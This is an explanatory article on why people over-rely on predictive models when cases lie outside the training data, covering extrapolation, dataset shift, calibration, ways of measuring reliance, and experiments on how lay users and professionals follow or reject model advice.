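# Over-reliance on AI predictions outside the training data, and how to communicate uncertainty

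## Predictions outside the conditions a model was fitted on

Over-reliance on AI means following a predictive model's advice when the advice is wrong. The risk is particularly high when a case differs from the model's training data, because accuracy can fall sharply while the output looks the same as usual. This problem affects doctors who use risk scores, loan officers, estate agents and anyone who asks a chatbot a question. Many of them are lay users, who make decisions with a model's help but have no training in statistics, even if they are experts in their own field. Designers can help these users judge how far to rely on a prediction by showing a confidence figure, a prediction set (a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability), a warning flag (a notice that a case is unlike the training data), or a description of the uncertainty in words.

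### Five flats and a sixth

Take an invented example. An estate agency has records of five sales, all of flats between 40 and 100 square metres. It fits a straight line to them by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total of squared errors. The result, in euros, is

price = 50,000 + 4,000 × area

The line is never off by more than 4,000 euros on the five sales, so the agency has some reason to be pleased with it. Then an owner asks for a valuation of a 250-square-metre flat. The clerk types in 250 and gets 1,050,000 euros. The figure appears in the same box as every other valuation, with no warning that the largest flat in the records measured 100 square metres.

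We can't tell from the five sales whether 1,050,000 euros is a bad estimate, because other formulas fit them nearly as well. One adds 10 × ((area − 70)² − 450) euros to the straight line, so prices curve gently upward, and another subtracts the same amount, so they curve downward.

| Area (m²) | Sale price (thousand €) | Straight line | Upward curve | Downward curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 208 | 210 | 214.5 | 205.5 |
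| 55 | 274 | 270 | 267.8 | 272.3 |
| 70 | 326 | 330 | 325.5 | 334.5 |
| 85 | 394 | 390 | 387.8 | 392.3 |
| 100 | 448 | 450 | 454.5 | 445.5 |
| 250 | no sale | 1,050 | 1,369.5 | 730.5 |

All three formulas stay within 8,500 euros of every sale. At 250 square metres the highest valuation is nearly twice the lowest.

Statisticians call this extrapolation. Penn State's *Extrapolation*, a page of the university's online statistics course, defines the "scope of the model" as the range of input values in the sample, and warns against predicting beyond it. It is easy to check whether a single input falls within that range, but the check gets harder with more inputs. A flat of 45 square metres is ordinary, and so is a flat with four bedrooms, but the records may contain no flat of 45 square metres with four bedrooms. The mathematics department at UT Austin illustrates this with a plot of two inputs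 in which the data fill an ellipse and the new point lies outside it. When a model takes in hundreds of inputs, or a whole photograph, users cannot make this comparison by eye.

The training distribution is the range and mix of cases from which a model's training data came, in this example ordinary flats of 40 to 100 square metres. An unfamiliar (technically, out-of-distribution) case is one unlike the training data. Unfamiliarity comes in degrees, and a flat of 105 square metres is barely outside the records. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that a model in real use is unlikely to meet data exactly like its training data.

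### Changed inputs and changed relations

Conditions can move away from the training data in two ways, and a person is much better placed to notice one than the other.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the model learned only an approximation of what separates cats from dogs, and that approximation was tested only on photographs. If the model relied on fur texture, for example, it may be useless on line drawings.

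The relation between inputs and answers can also change, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Researchers call this concept shift or concept drift. A well-documented case is EuroSCORE, a formula that uses facts about a heart surgery patient and the operation to estimate the probability of dying in hospital. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* (Jones, Loubani and colleagues, 2021) compared its predictions with actual deaths in the national records of the UK and Ireland. Among patients aged 80 or over, the average predicted risk barely changed, from 14.2% in 2002/2003 to 15.0% in 2015/2016, while actual deaths fell from 8.9% to 4.4%. The formula therefore overstated the risk by a factor of 1.6 at the start and 3.4 at the end. Jones and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to better care around the operation, and add that patients may have become fitter for their age, in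 which case the formula lacked an input that mattered. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) treats missing variables as a main reason why changed relations are common in tables of data, whereas with images the usual problem is changed inputs.

A clerk who reads "250 square metres" or a user who uploads a cartoon has an unusual input in front of them, but the form of an 82-year-old heart patient in 2016 looked ordinary. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes one type of change in the relation between inputs and correct answers that leaves the probability distribution of the inputs the same. Only outcomes reveal such a change, and they may arrive months later. For the same reason, the model cannot adjust by itself. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), it needs retraining, for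 instance on new examples with known answers.

Software can detect changes in the inputs before outcomes are known. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitoring system that did this using data from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Some of the shifts came from changes in laboratory assays, which a doctor at the bedside could easily have missed. A warning based on comparing inputs with the training data will not appear if only the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

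The flat of 250 square metres fits neither description neatly. We can't tell whether the relation between area and price changed beyond 100 square metres or the line never captured it, because without sales above that size there is no earlier relation to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is ill-defined wherever old and new inputs don't overlap. The distinction makes no difference to the clerk, because the case is unfamiliar either way.

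### Confidence, calibration and stated accuracy

The agency's line gives only a price. Many models also give a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A model that sorts photographs of moles might return "harmless, 80%". The methods developers use to calculate these figures can also fail on unfamiliar cases.

A model's confidence figures are useful to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Poor calibration leads directly to bad decisions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor who recommends a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overstates the risk, many patients have unnecessary biopsies.

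Good calibration in one place does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. In *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested EuroSCORE II, the successor to the formula that had overstated risk in Britain, at a hospital in Bogotá. It predicted an average death rate of 3.1%, but 117 of 1,486 operations (7.9%) ended in death. The model still ranked patients tolerably well. Its c-statistic was 0.74, which means that for a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died 74% of the time (a coin toss would score 0.5). Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues cannot tell whether the altitude, the large share of urgent operations or local care caused the underestimate.

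Developers normally measure stated accuracy, the success rate that users hear about, by splitting their records at random, fitting the model on one part and testing it on the held-out part. Both parts then come from the same training distribution. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, call this a best-case scenario for the model. In the agency example, a test on more flats of 40 to 100 square metres would confirm that the line is good for flats of that size.

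A model's stated accuracy applies only to a particular mix of cases. Suppose a model is right in 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy is 94.3% in an office where 2% of cases are unfamiliar, but 84.5% in an office where 30% are.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients, measurements and times all vary. One of their examples is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its c-statistic was 0.78 on a random test split. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases from similar patients, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner. The original 0.78 was accurate for that collection of X-rays but was a poor guide to how well the model could detect a fracture from the bone itself.

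In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The developer had reported c-statistics of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems got 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The meaning of a given score varied more. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff at the University of Michigan would need an alert at a score of 14, and staff at Emory Healthcare at 37. A score of 20 would therefore set off the alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients beforehand, which may explain some of the variation, but the tuning did not make a given score mean the same thing at every system.

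### Following and rejecting advice

A person who receives advice can follow it or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong. Liu and colleagues set this out in a table with four cells. With the labels that most researchers now use, it looks like this:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows the advice** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Person rejects the advice** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

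Over-reliance means following a model's prediction when it is wrong, as when a clerk uses the fitted line to quote 1,050,000 euros for a flat worth 700,000. Under-reliance means rejecting a prediction when it is right, as when a clerk discards a sound valuation of a 70-square-metre flat because an earlier error in the line's predictions embarrassed the office.

Liu and colleagues call the two errors "overtrust" and "undertrust", but the table records reliance, which is what people do with a model's advice. Trust is what they feel or say about the model, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A clerk with thirty valuations due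 by noon may use the line for all of them despite thinking poorly of it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that ratings of trust do not necessarily show whether people rely on a model appropriately. A buyer who wants to know about over-reliance therefore has to look at people's decisions rather than a satisfaction survey.

The table has its own weaknesses. It classifies each decision by its outcome, so a person who sensibly follows advice that is right nine times in ten is counted as over-relying on the tenth. It also counts rejecting wrong advice as a success even if the person then picks another wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which two people sort images into 1,000 classes and both can tell perfectly when the model is right. By the table their reliance is nearly faultless,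 yet one can expect to get 82% of the images right and the other 55%. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who appears to follow the model may simply have arrived at the same answer independently.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance using only the cases in which the person's own judgment differs from the model's. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person follows the model. The paper distinguishes between loss caused by following the model too often or too seldom overall and loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

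Whether a person or a model appears more accurate can depend on which cases are compared. In a hypothetical example, the two disagree on 40 yes-or-no questions. The model is right on the 30 familiar ones, and the person is right on the 10 unfamiliar ones.

| How the person decides | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 10 | 0 | 30 |
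| Follows 75%, chosen at random | 7.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Follows 50%, chosen at random | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Never follows | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Follows in the 30 familiar cases only | 0 | 0 | 40 |

A general warning that makes people follow predictions less often, without helping them tell which ones to doubt, moves them down the first four rows. Over-reliance and the number of correct decisions both fall at each step. Reliance is 75% in both the second and last rows, but the last row has 15 more correct answers. An evaluation that measured only how often people followed wrong advice would give "never follows" the same score as the last row.

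The same confusion can mislead researchers, who may conclude that people follow a model too little or too much when they may be following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which people with a model's help did better than people alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sorted the errors by the four-cell table, most of the loss came from following wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less. Real cases do not divide as cleanly as the 40 questions, and a person often cannot see which ones fall outside the conditions the model was fitted on. Where the agency can see this, it can use its line for flats up to 100 square metres and send a valuer to the flat of 250.

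## Why people without statistical training trust predictions too far

The clerk can see that 250 square metres is an unusual size for a flat. To act on that, the clerk also has to realise that the line's good record on ordinary flats is little evidence that it will be accurate for this one. Lay users can rarely test a model themselves, so they judge it by the information they have, such as an accuracy figure, a handful of results or how often its predictions match their own judgement. Most of this information comes from familiar cases.

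### Judging a model by its record

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it, and whether it still does after they have seen how well the model performs. They recruited 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, guessed whether one would want to see the other again, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some received no information about the model's accuracy. Others read that it was right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, they saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

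Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% after it, so people revised their view but were still somewhat influenced by the original figure. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

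A low enough score could outweigh the model's stated accuracy. In a follow-up with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. After a perfect score, people told the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people told it was 60% accurate. After a score of 55%, Yin and colleagues could not detect a difference. They widened the gap in a further experiment with 1,042 people, comparing stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and found that the stated accuracy mattered even after a score of 55%.

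People seem to have judged the model mainly against their own performance. Among the 1,994 participants, every group followed the model more after the feedback, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 68 participants had scored at least as well as the model. In the follow-up, however, people who had read 90% and then saw 55% did not clearly increase their reliance, even if their own score was lower still. If a model does better than you, that is a good reason to use it on similar cases, but it is not evidence of how well the model will do on different ones.

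A short record can also mislead by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time will get between 12 and 19 answers right in about 98% of runs of 20. The run may not include any unfamiliar cases either. If 2% of an office's cases are unfamiliar, there is a 67% chance that the first 20 include none.

Both halves of the speed-dating task used the same kind of case, so we need experiments that vary familiarity to learn how far people extend their expectations. There is some evidence that people pay little attention to where a model's data came from. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Participants mostly considered the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less often whether the training data were relevant.

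Failures on tasks that people find easy could warn them that a model's abilities don't match human ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures make people less willing to use an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults the tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, and these were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

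To maximise expected winnings, a person should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so seeing the success rate drop from 90% to 50% should lower the bid by 20 cents. But bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own descriptions, so their bids also reflected how well they thought they could write them.

The result on easy tasks is less settled. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a model's accuracy more than errors on hard tasks did. Average bids may also hide some learning, since someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

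### Judging a model by agreement

Many users never see a measure of how accurate a model is. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with little feedback on a model's accuracy judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about.

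In one experiment, 301 people judged 20 speed dates on which earlier participants had felt confident. Each person used one of three versions of a model, which gave the same answer as most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates. All three versions were right 70% of the time, and nobody received feedback. Participants then judged ten more dates that people felt unsure about, for which the three versions made identical predictions. Those who had used the version that always matched the majority switched to the model's answer more often than those who had used the 40% version, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate, and they followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

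Agreement was a poor guide partly because people were often confident and wrong. The majority answer was wrong on 6 of the 20 dates, and the version that always agreed repeated all six errors. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which found that professional radiologists make a related mistake. They overlook the statistical dependence between their own information and the AI's prediction. If a radiologist's judgment and a model's prediction are based on the same X-ray, they may agree because the same shadow led to both errors.

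Agreement can mislead even someone whose confidence is justified. Suppose the clerk has to say whether asking prices are too high, and feels sure about ordinary flats. The clerk and the model are each right about 95% of these flats, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), and the clerk will rightly conclude that the model is good at ordinary flats. On unfamiliar flats the model is right only 60% of the time, but the clerk has no firm opinion about those flats, so the model's errors there don't contradict anything the clerk is sure of. The clerk therefore relies on the model most for unfamiliar flats, because of trust formed on ordinary flats, where the clerk hardly needed its help.

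Lu and Yin's experiment has the same structure, because they measured how much people relied on the model for the dates they were unsure about. It shows that trust carries over to such cases. The model was right 70% of the time in both parts, so the experiment does not show how much harm this trust does when the model is less accurate in those cases.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall score after the first 20 dates. The score then affected how much people relied on the model, while their agreement with it had no clear effect. In a third experiment, with 402 people, disagreeing confidently with the model reduced reliance among people who otherwise agreed with it on dates they felt sure about. It had no detectable effect among people who agreed with the model on dates they were unsure about. A novice who is unsure of their own judgment may therefore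 keep following a model after seeing it make what looks like an obvious mistake.

### Following advice without checking it

People also follow wrong advice on questions they usually get right. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to say which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. The advice came from real image-recognition models, but Suresh and colleagues picked the questions so that half the advice was wrong.

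| Task | Correct without advice | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar animals | 58.7% | 90.7% | 21.9% |
| Crowd sizes | 71.9% | 90.4% | 35.4% |

A participant who followed the models' advice would have done reasonably well on a normal mix of questions. On ordinary test images, the models were right at least 72% of the time, about as accurate as people on crowds and more accurate on animals.

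Following advice is harder to excuse when there are signs that it may be wrong. Some of the crowd photographs were dark or blurred. For some of the animals, the model gave both options very low and nearly equal probabilities, which participants could see if they had access to a short video about the prediction. With these signs, people followed wrong advice less often, but still 59% of the time for crowds (compared with 70% without the signs) and 72% for animals (compared with 85%). People who watched other videos, which explained the model's training data, design and accuracy, tended to follow advice more, whether or not it was right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice also makes people less willing to decline to answer when they have that option.

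Training helps to some extent. Suresh and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of machine learning and of mathematics and logic. The 19 people who scored high in both areas resisted wrong advice better than most other groups, but still followed it too often. Among people with middling knowledge of machine learning, those who were good at mathematics and logic did better on wrong advice after watching all the videos. People judged their own expertise poorly, and more of those with low machine-learning scores called themselves experts than in either of the higher-scoring groups.

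Checking advice takes effort, and the more accurate an AI is, the less there is to gain from checking it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes this argument with a simple mathematical model of hiring. A recruiter can either go by the AI's signal or study the application thoroughly, which takes effort but always leads to the right decision. Suppose the recruiter dislikes that effort as much as a 20% risk of being wrong. Studying is then worthwhile only if, given the signal, the chance that the candidate is good is between 20% and 80%. A more accurate AI pushes more of these probabilities towards 0% or 100%, so the recruiter studies fewer applications and catches fewer of the remaining errors. As a result, the recruiter and AI together can become less accurate as the AI improves, until the AI is almost perfect.

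A recruiter can sensibly save effort by accepting extreme probabilities and checking only the other cases, as long as the extreme probabilities are reliable. But a model can also give an extreme probability to a case unlike those in its training data, and the recruiter then sees no reason to look closer.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from test results. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AIs whose accuracy they knew, and they practised with feedback first. The figures below cover the last 32 applications, are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics, and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.

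| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

These results support the theory less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The one-point difference between recruiters with the 75% and 85% AIs could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI's advantage was of borderline statistical significance on a finer scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI took ten seconds longer. The weaker AI seems to have slowed people down, and there is no clear sign that the better one made them careless. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ reliably between the groups.

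The recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate could also have reached about 85% by accepting every recommendation. They reached only 74%, so they lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

### Neglect of base rates

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that over-reliance is a form of base rate neglect. The base rate is how common an outcome is before anyone considers the particular case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often ignore it and judge only by the evidence in front of them. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that, for a lay user, the model's output takes the place of that evidence.

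Take a model that flags patients who may have a disease. Its recall is the share of ill patients it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged patient is ill is

(recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, a flagged patient has a 90% chance of being ill. In a general practice where 5% are ill, the chance is 32%. A doctor who takes "finds 90% of cases" to mean "90% likely to be ill" will be right in the clinic but will greatly overestimate the risk in the general practice. People can therefore be misled by a model in a new setting even if it still flags the same percentages of ill and healthy patients.

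Mikhaylova and colleagues offered this as a theory and did not run an experiment. If it were the main cause of over-reliance, we would expect people to give AI predictions too much weight in general. But Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave them too little, and that AI help did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports similar neglect of AI advice in an experiment with worded recommendations instead of probabilities.

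Forecasters also keep a good part of their own first estimate after receiving advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people moved their forecasts on average 41% of the way towards a personal AI's forecast and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. The weight on the AI's forecast was 55% under another calculation, which gives more influence to rounds where the first forecast and the advice were far apart.

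Base rate neglect is a plausible explanation for misreading a recall figure when the outcome is rare, but it does not explain over-reliance in general. The participants who compared crowd photographs had no reason to expect the larger crowd in one photograph rather than the other, so ignoring base rates should not have made their answers less accurate, yet they followed wrong advice 65% of the time. The theory could account for the radiologists' behavior if they neglected both the AI's prediction and how common the disease was.

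### When people reject good advice

Under-reliance can be just as persistent. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey summarise their earlier experiments, in which people had to choose between using only an algorithm's forecasts and using only their own. Most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance chose the algorithm. After seeing it make errors, people were much more likely to prefer human forecasts, even if they had seen the algorithm do better and accepted that it was better on average. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

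This seems to contradict the speed-dating result, where people relied more on a model after learning that it was wrong one time in five. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues showed participants the model's total score beside their own, usually lower, score and let them accept or reject each prediction, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one source for a whole series of forecasts.

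Experiments from 2016 suggest that people are more willing to use a model if they have some control over its forecasts. In one, 288 people forecast how well school students had done in a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. People who could adjust those forecasts, even by no more than 10 points, were considerably more willing to use the model, and their results improved. In another experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to whether people chose the model.

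Letting people adjust predictions helps only if they adjust the right ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

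These findings suggest that a general feeling of distrust is a poor reason to reject a model's advice. A person who rejects it needs to know something relevant that the model does not take into account, such as that a flat is far larger than any in the records. The findings concern only the cases that judges chose to override, so they do not show that people should follow every recommendation.

### Conditions that favour each error

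How much people trust an algorithm depends on the task and on their own expertise. Yin and colleagues report that Logg, Minson and Moore found people trusted predictions about music popularity and romantic matches more when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This preference weakened when the alternative was the person's own judgment. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites research by Castelo and colleagues showing that people are more averse to algorithms on subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes in a review of earlier studies that expertise in the field also tends to make people more resistant to algorithms. We should therefore expect more over-reliance from a new clerk who wants a number than from an experienced valuer who takes pride in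 judging flats.

People may follow a model to avoid blame, whatever they think of its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake when they can point to the algorithm. Public pressure can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, though rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

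The timing of feedback may matter most for unfamiliar cases. People turn against algorithms after seeing errors, but errors on rare cases are slow to appear. Until then, users can judge the model only by its good record on ordinary cases. The 250-square-metre flat may take a year to sell. If it then sells for far less than the line predicted, the agency may stop using the line for ordinary flats too.

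## What people do when a case is unlike the training data

A careful clerk would rely on the fitted line less for a flat of 250 square metres than for one of 70. To test whether people adjust this way, researchers have given them a mix of ordinary and unfamiliar cases, and the results conflict. In one study, people agreed with a model less often on unfamiliar defendants but slightly more often on unfamiliar biographies. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its errors on unusual flats than people who couldn't. The results differ partly because of how researchers measured reliance, and partly because of what people could see and already knew.

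### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues created unfamiliar cases by keeping one kind of case out of the training data. Two of their datasets are records of defendants. In ICPSR, the model predicts whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or miss a court date, and in COMPAS, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS), so younger defendants were unfamiliar. The third dataset consists of short online biographies, and the model predicts whether the person described is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. It was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar.

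The researchers chose these dividing lines to make the model's accuracy fall as much as possible, so the shift may be larger than users would see in ordinary work.

For each dataset, they recruited 1,296 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each person ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. They divided the participants into six groups. Three groups saw the model's prediction for every case, two practised with predictions and explanations but then decided without them, and one had no help. The table compares the group that had no help with the model alone.

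| Cases | People without help | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| ICPSR, familiar (25 and over) | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| ICPSR, unfamiliar (under 25) | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS, familiar (26 and over) | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| COMPAS, unfamiliar (under 26) | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies, familiar (longer) | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Biographies, unfamiliar (shorter) | 68.4% | 76.6% |

A coin toss would get about half the defendants right, so both people and model were close to guessing on the young ones.

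Liu and colleagues expected people to contribute most where the model was weakest. On familiar cases, all six groups were less accurate than the model in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, people were about as accurate as the model when judging young defendants, and no group beat it by more than chance could explain. Every group still did clearly worse than the model on short biographies. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases because the model's accuracy fell further than people's did.

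The researchers also counted how often people gave the same answer as the model. For the defendants, agreement was about 10 percentage points lower for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. For the biographies, it was usually up to 2 points higher for unfamiliar cases. The next table breaks this down by whether the model was right, and counts the groups in which the difference was statistically clear.

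| Agreement on unfamiliar cases, compared with familiar ones | All predictions | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Lower in all 6 groups | Lower in 5 groups | Lower in all 6 groups |
| COMPAS | Lower in 4 groups | No clear difference | Lower in 3 groups |
| Biographies | Higher in 1 group | Higher in 5 groups | No clear difference in 5 groups |

At first sight, people seem to have been more careful with young defendants. They followed fewer wrong predictions, although with the ICPSR data they also rejected more correct ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised the model was more likely to be wrong about these defendants.

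### What the agreement figures can show

In ICPSR, people's judgments also matched the model's predictions less often in the three groups that never saw a prediction while deciding, so distrust of the model's advice on a case can't explain the drop in those groups.

Some of that fall in agreement follows from lower accuracy alone. If a person is right about 60.9% of defendants, the model is right about 68.4%, and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same answer 54% of the time. With the accuracies for young defendants, 55.9% and 55.0%, they will give the same answer 51% of the time. The actual fall was larger, so people and the model must also have weighed the facts about young defendants differently. But this too could happen without anyone noticing that the cases were unlike the model's training data.

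The COMPAS results support the same conclusion. All three groups that saw no predictions agreed with the model less on young defendants than on others, but only one of the three groups that saw predictions did so. Seeing a prediction may have led people to agree with it when they would otherwise have disagreed. The ICPSR results are more direct evidence of this effect. On young defendants, all three groups that saw predictions matched the model's wrong predictions more often than people who had no help. Yet seeing predictions made no detectable difference to overall accuracy in either set of defendants.

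To explain why the biographies showed the opposite result, Liu and colleagues propose that people turn to the model when a short biography gives them too little information, but that a longer one makes them confident enough to overrule the model even when it is right. This fits the finding that the one group with clearly higher agreement overall had seen the predictions. It also fits interviews with 15 people in a pilot study, who felt surer about professions than about defendants. One participant said that a biography gave more background on a person's life.

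But those interviews compared biographies with defendants, not long biographies with short ones. People without help were more accurate on the short biographies, 68.4% against 63.5%. They also matched the model's right answers more often on short biographies, without having seen those answers. Part of the rise in agreement therefore came from people getting more biographies right by themselves. They may still have felt less sure about the short ones.

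The extra agreement also wasn't a mistake. The model was less accurate on short biographies than on long ones, but at 76.6% it was still much more accurate than people working alone. It had no such lead on young defendants. Whether to follow a model on an unfamiliar case depends on how its accuracy on such cases compares with your own. If the model is less accurate than usual, that is a reason to check, but it is still the better guide if you are less accurate than it is.

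*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports an experiment on reliance under covariate shift. Its main finding, according to a one-sentence summary by Lai and colleagues, is that people relied on the model more for unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. Lai and colleagues call this surprising, though it is less so given Lu and Yin's finding that trust formed on cases people feel sure about carries over to cases they don't. If unfamiliar cases are harder for people as well as for the model, people may rely on the model more just as it becomes less accurate. The summary is too short to establish whether this happened, or whether the extra reliance led to any wrong decisions that people would otherwise have got right.

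### Seeing how the model works

One possible remedy is to show users the model's reasoning so that they might spot flaws in it. Liu and colleagues tried this with interactive explanations. Participants could use sliders to change a defendant's age or number of prior arrests, choose a different offence, and see whether the prediction changed. For biographies, they could delete words.

People who could use interactive explanations while deciding were more likely to call the model's help useful than those who saw fixed explanations, for both sets of defendants. But the interactive explanations did not make them more accurate or reduce how often they followed wrong predictions. They took 12 minutes over the whole task, compared with 7 minutes for the others.

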